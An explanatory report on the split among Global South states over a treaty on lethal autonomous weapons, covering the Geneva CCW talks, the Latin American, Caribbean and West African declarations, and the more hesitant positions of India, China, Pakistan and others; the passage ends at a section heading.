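# Global South divisions over a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons

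## What would a treaty on autonomous weapons do, and who decides on one?

Autonomous weapons, once activated, use sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human action. United Nations documents usually call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, and the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on them in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The main dispute is whether the existing law of war is enough or whether states should negotiate a treaty. Developing countries are divided on this. Latin American, Caribbean and West African states have issued joint declarations calling for a treaty, while India and several others have resisted one or held back. India has shifted its position since 2023.

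"Global South" refers to the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, but it has no agreed membership. This report includes the Gulf states because they belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states. It excludes Türkiye, a NATO member, and treats China separately as a major military power.

### The weapons in question

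A small aircraft can carry a warhead and a sensor that detects radar signals. Its crew enter an area to search and a type of radar to look for, then launch it. If the sensor picks up a matching signal, the aircraft dives onto the source without needing further input from the crew. At launch, the crew do not know which radar it will hit, when it will hit it, or whether it will find one. A remotely piloted drone can look much the same and fly most of its route on autopilot, but a person at a screen chooses the specific vehicle or building and decides to fire on it.

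The US Department of Defense also classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, regardless of how advanced the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress. A semi-autonomous weapon ("human in the loop") engages only targets that a person has selected. A human-supervised weapon ("on the loop") lets an operator watch and halt an attack. An autonomous weapon ("out of the loop") needs no human intervention after activation.

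The negotiators in Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), use a similar description. Their December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The word "lethal" in the usual name is a little misleading, because the definition also covers systems that only injure people or damage objects. A weapon still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand, so the definition includes the radar-hunting aircraft.

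Just before the GGE finished its work in September 2026, its chair explained on the record how to read this definition. According to a United Nations transcript, whether a system qualifies depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A weapon counts as autonomous if its crew give it a class of objects to look for and its software chooses among them. The chair distinguished this from a case in which the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation as the target.

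### What a treaty would add

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, already applies to every weapon. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, to take precautions, and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. A legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a protocol to an existing treaty, would add specific rules for autonomous weapons. Unlike a political declaration, it would legally bind the states that joined it.

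Russia sees no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that international humanitarian law applies in full and that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria argued at the same meeting that without common rules each state would interpret the law in its own way, which would undermine it.

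The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, has given the most precise account of what a treaty might add. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that go beyond existing law. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier, but not one who is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking that rule. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

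The second rule would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can be military targets temporarily. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A weapon working from a stored description of the bus might still attack it, while a person watching might notice the change and call off the attack.

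Both rules would forbid some attacks that are lawful today. How serious this drawback is depends on how well machines would perform in battle, and neither the working paper nor Russia's statement cites trial results. Even the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution that points towards negotiations, acknowledges that new technologies could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances.

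Most supporters want a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The usual version would prohibit weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people, according to *Killer Robots* (2024) by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty. For example, it would prohibit a drone that soldiers release over a town to attack anyone its software classifies as an armed man.

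A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order would belong in the regulated tier, so the navy could keep it under conditions. The crew might have to leave it off unless they expect an attack, restrict its fire to objects that move like missiles, keep it clear of civilian air routes, and be able to shut it off. The December 2025 draft lists similar limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements.

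How strict the regulated tier would be depends largely on what "meaningful human control" requires. The phrase means that people must understand and influence a use of force enough to answer for it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes the delegations' September 2026 debate over the details. Singapore objected to wording that seemed to demand control throughout an operation, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no one could intervene meaningfully. Bangladesh had the opposite concern, that human involvement would become "merely remote or procedural".

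The ICRC argued in that debate that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a given attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. On this view, the missile-defence gun can meet the requirement because its crew make the relevant judgements when they decide where, when and against what to activate it. The requirement would be much harder to meet with a weapon that roams a city for days, since its users could hardly foresee what it would encounter.

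### Geneva and New York

States discuss autonomous weapons in two forums. One is in Geneva, where they meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and its protocols set rules for particular weapons. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to blind. The parties could add a protocol on autonomous weapons, which would bind each state that accepted it.

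The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, and the first took place in May 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At their Fifth Review Conference in 2016, the parties established a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. All of these meetings work by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

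The General Assembly includes all 193 UN members and decides by majority. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a draft resolution before the full Assembly does. The resolutions do not bind states, so in December 2025 the Assembly could only call upon the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to work towards completing the task of their Group of Governmental Experts "with a view to future negotiations".

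Suppose that a state proposes opening treaty negotiations in 2027 and every other state except one agrees. In Geneva, the one state's objection blocks the proposal, although 127 of the 128 parties want it. The chair then has to look for something the objector can accept, which often means more talks. In New York, the General Assembly adopts the proposal by 192 votes to 1, but the objector can stay away from the negotiations and need not join the resulting treaty. The Assembly voted in 2016 to open talks on a ban on nuclear weapons, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away.

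At the CCW talks in Geneva in 2018, delegates from 88 states negotiated for a week and approved a report that recommended only further exploration of options, according to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*. The UN General Assembly in New York can act without consensus, and it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 although four states voted against it. By September 2026, 70 of the 128 CCW parties supported moving to negotiations, as Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough to start them.

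Human Rights Watch blames the consensus rule for the lack of results in Geneva and says that a handful of military powers have exploited it. It prefers the UN General Assembly, where states can also take up human rights, ethics and the risk of an arms race. The case for Geneva is that the states with the most advanced weapons take part there. Russia calls discussion in any other forum counterproductive, and the United Kingdom considers the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work. A treaty that those states had helped to write would be more likely to cover existing weapons. It would probably also be weaker, since each of them could block any provision it disliked.

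### From the 2023 appeal to the text of September 2026

On 5 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed to states to negotiate a treaty by 2026 that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Six weeks later, the CCW parties instead asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Elements are components such as definitions or prohibitions. The final phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept the task.

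The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals in 2024 into a draft that delegates call the rolling text, and he kept revising it. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, with many informal consultations in between.

The December 2025 version has five parts. The first gives the definition, and the second affirms that IHL applies. The third would prohibit the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The fourth covers legal reviews, testing and training, and the fifth covers accountability, on the principle that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. Much of this restates states' existing duties. The more specific limits, such as those on the area and duration of an operation,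 would add the most in practice, but the draft mostly phrases them as things that states "should" do.

The GGE adopted its final text in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Official accounts give the date as 4 September, because the chair had stopped the clock that evening, a diplomatic device that lets a session end on time on paper. In den Bosch's summary of the contents follows the outline of the rolling text:

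- a definition of autonomous weapons
- an affirmation that IHL applies, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of "control and human judgement"
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life
- provisions on responsibility and accountability

Two days before the talks ended, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters from the draft. Some delegations had objected that its use of "shall" was treaty language, and the chair thought that "should" might weaken existing obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September. Human Rights Watch lists further cuts, which it attributes to pressure from Russia, the United States and others. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of systems.

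According to Human Rights Watch, the text also refers only to IHL, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The summary by In den Bosch uses the slightly broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict". The difference matters for whether the text leaves room for human rights law, as Panama and Bangladesh wanted.

The July 2026 draft already lacked both rules the ICRC wanted. The prohibited tier in the September text remains close to what international humanitarian law already forbids. In December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again urged states to take up a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

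The text is also not binding. The GGE recommended only that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted the conference to use them as the basis for negotiating a protocol. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

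On 25 August, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their 2023 appeal for a treaty, calling the November conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties could not agree there on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. A year earlier, Liu (2025) had warned in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The 2023 appeal called for the treaty to be finished by 2026, but with less than a month of the year left, states have not begun negotiating it.

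## What did the Latin American, Caribbean and West African declarations call for?

Between February 2023 and April 2024, three regional groups of developing countries called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Latin American and Caribbean states did so in Costa Rica, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) in Trinidad and Tobago, and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Sierra Leone. All three texts are political declarations that commit governments to press for negotiations but do not legally limit what any government may build, buy or use.

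### Belén, February 2023

Costa Rica and a local non-governmental organisation, FUNPADEM, held the first conference on 23 and 24 February 2023. The resulting Belén Communiqué appears in full in a 2024 compilation of states' views for the UN General Assembly. The delegates agreed to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. They also agreed to develop common positions, work with international organisations, campaigners and academics, and keep discussing recommendations among themselves.

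Accounts of who endorsed the text differ slightly. The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons* gives 33 countries, which would be every independent state in Latin America and the Caribbean. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, a campaign release, also gives 33 but lists only 29 states from the region as attending, and Nicaragua is not among them. The communiqué refers to "the delegates of the Latin American and Caribbean States" without naming the states.

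On 25 March 2023, at a summit in Santo Domingo, the leaders of the Ibero-American countries adopted a communiqué that repeated most of the Belén text's wording. They added a reference to the responsibility of non-state armed groups. The 22 countries that submitted this version to the UN include Nicaragua and two NATO members, Spain and Portugal.

### Port of Spain, September 2023

CARICOM's agency for crime and security hosted the second conference, on 5 and 6 September 2023. According to CARICOM, the agency's partners were the attorney general's office of Trinidad and Tobago, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International. CARICOM has 15 members, including Montserrat, a British territory. It presented the declaration as a regional position and did not list the governments that endorsed it.

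The Caribbean states' declaration, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, committed them to work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would prohibit "unpredictable or uncontrollable" weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, as well as weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons". It would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

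*Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"* (Richards, 2023) reports that the Caribbean states also used the declaration to ask international organisations, the private sector and others for funds, technical help and training, so that they could take a meaningful part in negotiations. They wanted national legislation to follow a treaty. Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, Reginald Armour, planned to recommend such legislation to the cabinet without waiting for a treaty.

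### Freetown, April 2024

Sierra Leone co-sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, then offered to host a conference for West Africa, which took place in Freetown on 17 and 18 April 2024. The country's president called it the first African regional gathering on the subject (Bio, 2024, *Keynote Address by His Excellency Brigadier General (Retired) Dr. Julius Maada Bio*).

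The delegates committed to supporting the urgent negotiation of a treaty "with specific prohibitions and regulations", according to ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024). They promised to strengthen regional cooperation and to talk with campaigners, academics and international organisations. They also endorsed work towards a common regional position.

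The communiqué's standing is somewhat uncertain. Sierra Leone sent it to the UN as "the agreed position" of the ECOWAS states on the need for a treaty, but the delegates had described a common position as still to come. The two descriptions are compatible if the states had agreed that they wanted a treaty but not on what it should contain. It is also unclear which governments the communiqué covers, because it does not list the states that attended, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS.

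### How the wording differs

| | Belén | Port of Spain | Freetown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Does not specify which weapons | Unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can act without meaningful human control; weapons that target people | Does not specify which weapons |
| Regulate | Does not specify which weapons | All other autonomous weapons | Does not specify which weapons |
| Meaningful human control | "Paramount", to prevent further dehumanisation of war and ensure accountability | Indispensable over the use of force | "Critical" for upholding ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations |
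| Forum | CCW "and other multilateral forums" | Encourages work in the UN General Assembly and "other inclusive multilateral forums" | Does not name one |

The Caribbean declaration is the most demanding. Its ban on weapons that target people matches one of the two rules that the ICRC wants to add to existing law. A state that accepted this ban could not use an autonomous drone against enemy soldiers, even in open country with no civilians nearby. The Belén and Freetown texts are compatible with such a ban, but also with a much narrower treaty that prohibited only weapons that no one could use lawfully. The West African delegates noted the Secretary-General's call to prohibit weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, but they did not adopt it as their own.

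Neither the Belén nor the Freetown text defines meaningful human control. Several of the same governments had already gone further in Geneva, where 13 delegations, including Costa Rica, Sierra Leone and Nigeria, proposed a draft Protocol VI to the CCW in July 2022. Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic joined later. The draft would ban making, transferring or using autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, including those whose behaviour they cannot predict, explain or trace. For other autonomous weapons, it would require limits on targets and operations like those in the GGE's later draft, and a way for people to switch the system off.

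The Caribbean and West African states were both concerned about autonomous weapons spreading to armed groups. The Caribbean declaration also covers policing and border security, and calls on states to address discrimination based on race, ethnicity, religion, gender and other characteristics. The West African delegates blamed weak international regulation of the arms trade for worsening conflict and terrorism in their region. They warned more generally that unequal development of new technologies could reinforce inequality and "foster prejudice". The Belén text comes closest to addressing race when it lists the UN's special rapporteur on racism among those who have expressed concern.

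### Where to negotiate, and who is left out of Geneva

The Belén communiqué leaves room for other forums alongside the CCW in Geneva but contains no decision to use them. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch acknowledge this in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, although they want negotiations to leave Geneva. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) nevertheless welcomed a "decision to work in alternative forums" beyond the CCW.

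The vague wording hid a disagreement over which forum should handle the issue. At the conference, Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed possible action outside the CCW, notably in the General Assembly or the UN Human Rights Council. Argentina told the UN in 2024 that the CCW was the appropriate forum because it had ten years of experience and included the most technologically advanced states, though it accepted that discussions elsewhere could help. Costa Rica asked for an open-ended negotiating mandate "within the framework of the United Nations", which does not specify a forum either.

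CCW membership helps to explain why Caribbean states prefer the General Assembly. The states at the 2023 Belén conference that had not joined the CCW included the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Guyana, Haiti, Saint Lucia, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago. They had no say in its consensus decisions, but in the General Assembly each has the same vote as Russia or the United States. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), by Article 36, a British member of the campaign, counts bringing these countries into the debate among the communiqué's main achievements.

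Caribbean states could also gain a say by joining the convention. Caribbean Times' *CARIBBEAN-Region urged to be fully prepared to deal with lethal autonomous weapons* reports on a two-day CARICOM workshop in Port of Spain. Melanie Regimbal of the UN's disarmament office said the aim was to bring in many of the Caribbean states still outside the convention. Joining would give each state a veto over a decision to negotiate, but every other party would keep its own veto.

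### Why these states want a treaty

The governments' most distinctive argument is about crime. Costa Rica, which describes itself as an "unarmed democracy", fears that criminal groups could use autonomous weapons to protect drug shipments, control territory and attack the police. It adds that hackers could change a system's targets. Caribbean governments worry about gangs, and Richards notes that murders have surged in Jamaica, the Bahamas, and Trinidad and Tobago. The Caribbean diplomat Sir Ronald Sanders told the Port of Spain conference that the weapons were already a "clear and present danger", according to his newspaper summary of the address (Sanders 2023, *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons*). ECOWAS delegates said such weapons might spread because they may become easy to copy and therefore easy to trade.

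A treaty binds states and cannot directly bind gangs, so it would have to work by reducing the supply of weapons. This argument therefore depends on rules on production and transfer. The draft Protocol VI contains such rules, and Argentina wants states to tighten their export controls, including those on software and other intangible technology. The GGE's chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing from the September 2026 text, which weakens it on the point that matters most to these governments.

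A second reason is exposure to weapons that other countries make. Stop Killer Robots' *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas* (2020) argues that Latin America uses artificial intelligence mainly in industry, finance, health, communications and education, but could suffer seriously from autonomous weapons developed elsewhere. The Caribbean states linked their vulnerability to the gap in technology. Some states told the UN in 2024 that the risks might fall disproportionately on the Global South. These concerns explain why the countries see little military benefit to set against the risks, but do not establish that an attack on them is likely. Barbados did acknowledge in Port of Spain that the weapons could give their users a significant advantage.

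Treaty supporters elsewhere are more concerned about rival armies. Pakistan, which also wants a new CCW protocol, told the UN that weapons acting at machine speed would leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. It singled out regions with high tensions and "a history of accidental launch incidents", an apparent reference to the missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in March 2022. Cuba mainly argues that autonomy would make it difficult or impossible to attribute an unlawful attack to a person or a state.

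Supporters also point to earlier disarmament treaties. Stop Killer Robots cites the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco as evidence that the region can lead. The treaty made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone and now has 33 parties. Docherty and Wareham draw on the treaties banning anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, which willing states negotiated without a consensus rule, and say such processes can produce a strong treaty in 15 months or less.

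These precedents come mostly from campaigners. The Belén text instead cites the 2014 proclamation of Latin America and the Caribbean as a "Zone of Peace", and the Freetown text mentions neither Tlatelolco nor the nuclear ban. Tlatelolco is also an imperfect model for what the declarations request. Its members could keep nuclear weapons off their own territory by agreeing among themselves. They could do the same with autonomous weapons, but neither declaration proposes a regional ban. Both call for global rules, which depend on countries outside their regions.

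### The campaigners and the Red Cross

Campaign groups attended these meetings and helped to organise them. Stop Killer Robots held its own international gathering just before the Belén conference, where Docherty urged governments to open negotiations, and it was a partner in the Port of Spain conference. The ICRC also pressed for a treaty. Its president, Spoljaric Egger (2023), warned the Belén delegates in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference* that people could lose control over the use of force if states do not constrain autonomous weapons. Before the Caribbean states adopted their text, the ICRC's director for the Americas asked them to "agree a strong regional declaration" (ICRC, *Regulating autonomous weapons*).

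Some of the language probably came from these groups. The Caribbean call to ban weapons that target people follows a demand shared by the ICRC and the campaign, and both the Caribbean and the West African texts use "digital dehumanisation", a phrase the campaign often uses. But the governments also exercised their own judgement. The passages on gangs, border security and arms trafficking reflect regional problems that had received little attention in Geneva, and Argentina's 2024 submission departs from the campaign's position on several points.

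### What the declarations cost their supporters

Most of the endorsing states have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up, so they lose little by calling for a ban. Docherty and Wareham name ten countries among those investing heavily in military artificial intelligence, including China, India, Russia and the United States. None of the ten is in the regions that issued the declarations. The declarations are therefore weak evidence that the main producers would accept a treaty.

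The objection is less convincing for Brazil, which attended the Belén conference and has an arms industry that exports military aircraft. Smaller producers may also want to stay free to develop autonomous weapons later. Argentina told the UN that no measure should limit a state's right to develop, buy, produce or use autonomous technologies, and that rules should not reserve the benefits of these technologies for advanced countries. It also wanted political declarations and codes of conduct alongside binding rules. Argentina had helped to propose the draft Protocol VI, so even a committed supporter of a treaty saw potential drawbacks.

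### The Manila meeting

The Philippines, an observer at Belén, held a meeting for the Indo-Pacific on 13 and 14 December 2023 with the campaign group Nonviolence International Southeast Asia. Participants represented more than 30 countries, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *SFA Manalo Called on Indo-Pacific States to Actively Shape Rules* (2023). The department had said beforehand that the organisers planned to summarise the participants' views in a report. The Philippines later sent the UN its own report on the meeting. Unlike the three declarations, this report did not commit the participating governments to seek a treaty.

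At the meeting, representatives of Pacific island states raised a concern absent from the Belén and Freetown texts. They said autonomous submarine warfare could damage the marine life on which their people's livelihoods depend. They were responding to the view, held by some people, that such warfare is relatively acceptable because few civilians are underwater.

The Philippines itself wants a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, but would exclude missile-defence systems that only intercept incoming attacks. Singapore, which also took part, supports prohibiting some weapons and limiting others, and likewise considers the GGE the right forum. But in its 2024 submission to the UN, Singapore asked only for "the elements of an instrument" and did not call for that instrument to be legally binding.

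## Why have India and some other developing countries held back?

India would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and it has said it could support a political agreement. But it wants states to agree on a narrow definition first, and to keep the subject in the CCW, where any party can block a decision. Türkiye gives similar reasons for holding back. China says it wants a binding ban, but only on a small class of weapons. Iran has objected mostly to particular wording, and Saudi Arabia did not tell the First Committee why it abstained in 2023.

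India's ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the GGE talks in Geneva in 2017 and 2018, the group's first two years. The Wire's *Amidst Calls for a Ban, India Leads the Debate* describes one of those meetings, which drew representatives of over 80 governments. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, and Indian delegates still treat them as the foundation for any agreement. A chair should be neutral, so Gill's work does not show what India wanted, but it may help explain why the government defends the group so firmly. India has not given that as a reason.

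India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, as do Iran, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. The Movement has called for a legally binding instrument, but its joint positions do not bind its members, and India voted against the 2023 resolution.

### Definitions first

Opponents of an early treaty often call it premature, and India bases this argument mainly on the lack of agreed definitions. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) said that consensus on characteristics and definitions "must be the priority". Ray also said that India could support a "politically binding instrument" based on the guiding principles.

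India wants a much narrower definition of lethal autonomous weapons than the GGE's. Under its 2025 working paper, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a weapon would have to be lethal in both its design and its use, and would have to identify, select and engage targets with no person in or on the loop at any of those steps. The rules would cover only weapons designed for use against people, and would exclude uncrewed vehicles.

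The radar-hunting aircraft described earlier would therefore fall outside India's rules, because its target is a radar. A drone that hunts armed men would also fall outside the rules if an operator watches and can call off the attack. A drone that hunts them unsupervised is the obvious case for regulation, but the rules might not cover it either, because a drone is an uncrewed vehicle.

Treaty supporters reply that negotiators can settle the definition while they write the rules. The Philippines told the UN General Assembly in 2024 that states did not need an exact definition to negotiate. In September 2025 a group of delegations called the rolling text "a sufficient basis" for the GGE to fulfil its mandate (ICT4Peace, *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, 2025). Supporters also argue that delay is risky. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the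 GGE in March 2026 that weapons with increasing autonomy were already a reality (United Nations transcript). The GGE's chair said that month that progress was urgent (Le Poidevin, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, 2026).

The argument is weaker now than in 2023 because the GGE adopted a definition by consensus in September 2026, and India did not block it. India could still object to using that definition in a treaty.

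### Whether existing law is enough

Türkiye's delegate said that existing international law would be enough, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). India says that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, but it supports some new regulation. The ban it proposes covers only weapons that nobody could use lawfully anyway. For other weapons, each state would apply the regulations "in accordance with national policies and requirements". Safeguards such as automatic deactivation would be voluntary.

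India's drafting requests show how much this would leave to governments. They appear in the Permanent Mission of India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025):

- States would be "encouraged to" reduce risks, where the draft said that they "should".
- Limits on targets, duration and area would apply "where appropriate and feasible".
- The rules would cover the use of weapons but not their development.
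- The text would refer to human judgement and drop human control.

Six months later India said it was "not entirely opposed" to a phrase combining control and judgement. The Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India on Chair's Text* (2025) added that people could satisfy the requirement through earlier decisions in design, programming and mission planning. An officer planning a mission might meet the ICRC's standard of control over the effects of a specific attack, but a programmer who finished the software years earlier could not without knowing where soldiers would use it or who would be nearby.

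Pakistan has the best reply to the claim that existing law is enough. It told the UN General Assembly that if this were true, the CCW would not have needed its protocols. India has joined the protocol on landmines and cites it with approval, so it already accepts that specific binding rules can be useful. Even China told the Assembly there was "considerable uncertainty" about whether humanitarian law could deal with autonomous weapons.

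Some Indian analysts share the government's doubts about a ban. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, considers an outright ban probably impossible and recommends guidelines.

### One forum or two

India's most consistent argument is that the talks should stay in the CCW, which it says balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns, and that "parallel mandates and processes" duplicate effort. It gave this reason for voting against the 2023 resolution. It repeated the point when it abstained a year later (Permanent Mission of India, *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2024).

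In 2025 India voted in favour and thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns. It still called the CCW the appropriate forum, and it abstained on a paragraph about human rights law because it considers the subject outside the First Committee's remit. India set out this position in *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India, 2025).

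India repeated this argument at a later UN session on military AI, probably in mid-2026. NDTV reports that India's representative warned about the growing number of parallel processes and pointed to the country's framework for "trustworthy AI in defence" as a possible model. Other countries have also worried about competing processes, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024).

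Supporters of General Assembly talks answer that the Geneva talks leave countries out and move too slowly. Indonesia told the First Committee in 2023 that the resolution would bring in states that had not joined the CCW. Egypt called the GGE's progress "quite minimal" and blamed states that believed they could keep an absolute lead in these weapons. Like India, Pakistan prefers the CCW, but it voted for the resolution because it thought other UN bodies could play a complementary role.

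The history of cluster munitions gives India's argument some support. Governments that wanted a ban negotiated their own treaty outside the CCW and completed it in 2008. Brazil told the First Committee in 2023 that it had stayed out because a parallel negotiation did not strengthen the CCW, and that the treaty had serious loopholes. India, Pakistan, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained with Brazil on that year's resolution about the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way would probably start without several of these states.

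### Stigma and precision

India describes technology as "value-neutral" and warns against stigmatising it for fear of misuse. It says emerging technologies could reduce poverty, especially in developing countries. In March 2025 its delegates argued that legal duties at the design stage would "stall innovation and hamper R&D".

Treaty supporters say they want to restrict weapons, not civilian technology. Costa Rica, for example, wants governments to use new technologies for health care, education and climate action. The Philippines does not oppose military AI for navigation or precision guidance. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers set a precedent by leaving other uses of lasers alone. Not all developing countries share India's worry. In its *General Statement* (2023), the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka told the GGE that Sri Lanka was "encouraged" by growing calls for regulation.

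India's concern has some basis. The Philippines also suggested that states with export controls consider restricting software that identifies targets for offensive weapons. Similar software could help rescuers find survivors after an earthquake, so a badly drafted control could restrict both. This is a good reason to draft carefully, but a weak reason to have no treaty.

India also argues that more precise targeting could save civilian lives and improve compliance with the law, though its working paper cites no trials or combat data for this. The Philippines, on the other side of the debate, accepts that AI could improve precision. But a precise weapon can still select the wrong target. A drone might strike within a metre of where it aimed and kill a soldier who was surrendering. Egypt also objected in 2023 that even if an algorithm could determine what was legal, it could never determine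 what was ethical.

### China, Türkiye, Iran and Saudi Arabia

China told the First Committee in 2023 that it supported negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right". It abstained on the resolution because it wanted to keep the talks in the CCW and thought the text confused lethal autonomous weapons with autonomous weapons in general.

The following year China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" weapons and take measures to reduce the risks of "acceptable" ones. In a 2022 working paper, China had listed five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, operate without human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If the ban covered only weapons with all five, an off switch would be enough to exempt a weapon. Few armies would want a weapon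 without one, so China would give up very little.

Türkiye's reasons are close to India's. It told the First Committee that weapons without meaningful human control were undesirable and conflicted with humanitarian law. But it feared that a treaty without an agreed definition "might be open to abuse", and that rules could restrict access to civilian technology. It preferred to start with a code of conduct and confidence-building measures. It abstained partly because it still saw a risk that another process would compete with the CCW.

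Iran, which has not joined the CCW, said in 2023 that the resolution did not clearly define the weapons. It also objected to a reference to human rights, to the mention of an event that had excluded some states, and to attempts to broaden the GGE beyond the convention's members. None of these is an argument against a treaty itself. In 2025 Iran, Russia and the United States were the three states that requested votes on the resolution or its paragraphs, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

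Saudi Arabia has also repeatedly abstained. Its delegate spoke only about ammunition after the 2023 vote, calling ammunition management a matter of each state's national security. The kingdom may take the same view of autonomous weapons, but that is an inference.

### Pakistan

Pakistan supported a ban early on and has since proposed detailed rules for a CCW protocol. It agrees with India that the CCW is the right forum, but the two countries agree on very little else.

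| | India, 2025 | Pakistan, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Left open; could support a political instrument | New CCW protocol |
| Weapons covered | Fully autonomous, lethal in design and use, designed for use against people | All that can apply lethal force and need no human intervention after activation |
| Prohibit | Use of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Development, production, transfer and use of weapons that people cannot control, understand and predict, or that cannot comply with humanitarian law |
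| Other weapons | Regulations on use, which each state applies nationally; voluntary safeguards | Limits on duration, area and number of attacks; only objects that are military by nature as targets |

Pakistan's limit on targets would rule out autonomous attacks on people, as the ICRC wants. India would regulate weapons designed for such attacks, but ban only the use of those that could never comply with the law.

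### Testing four explanations

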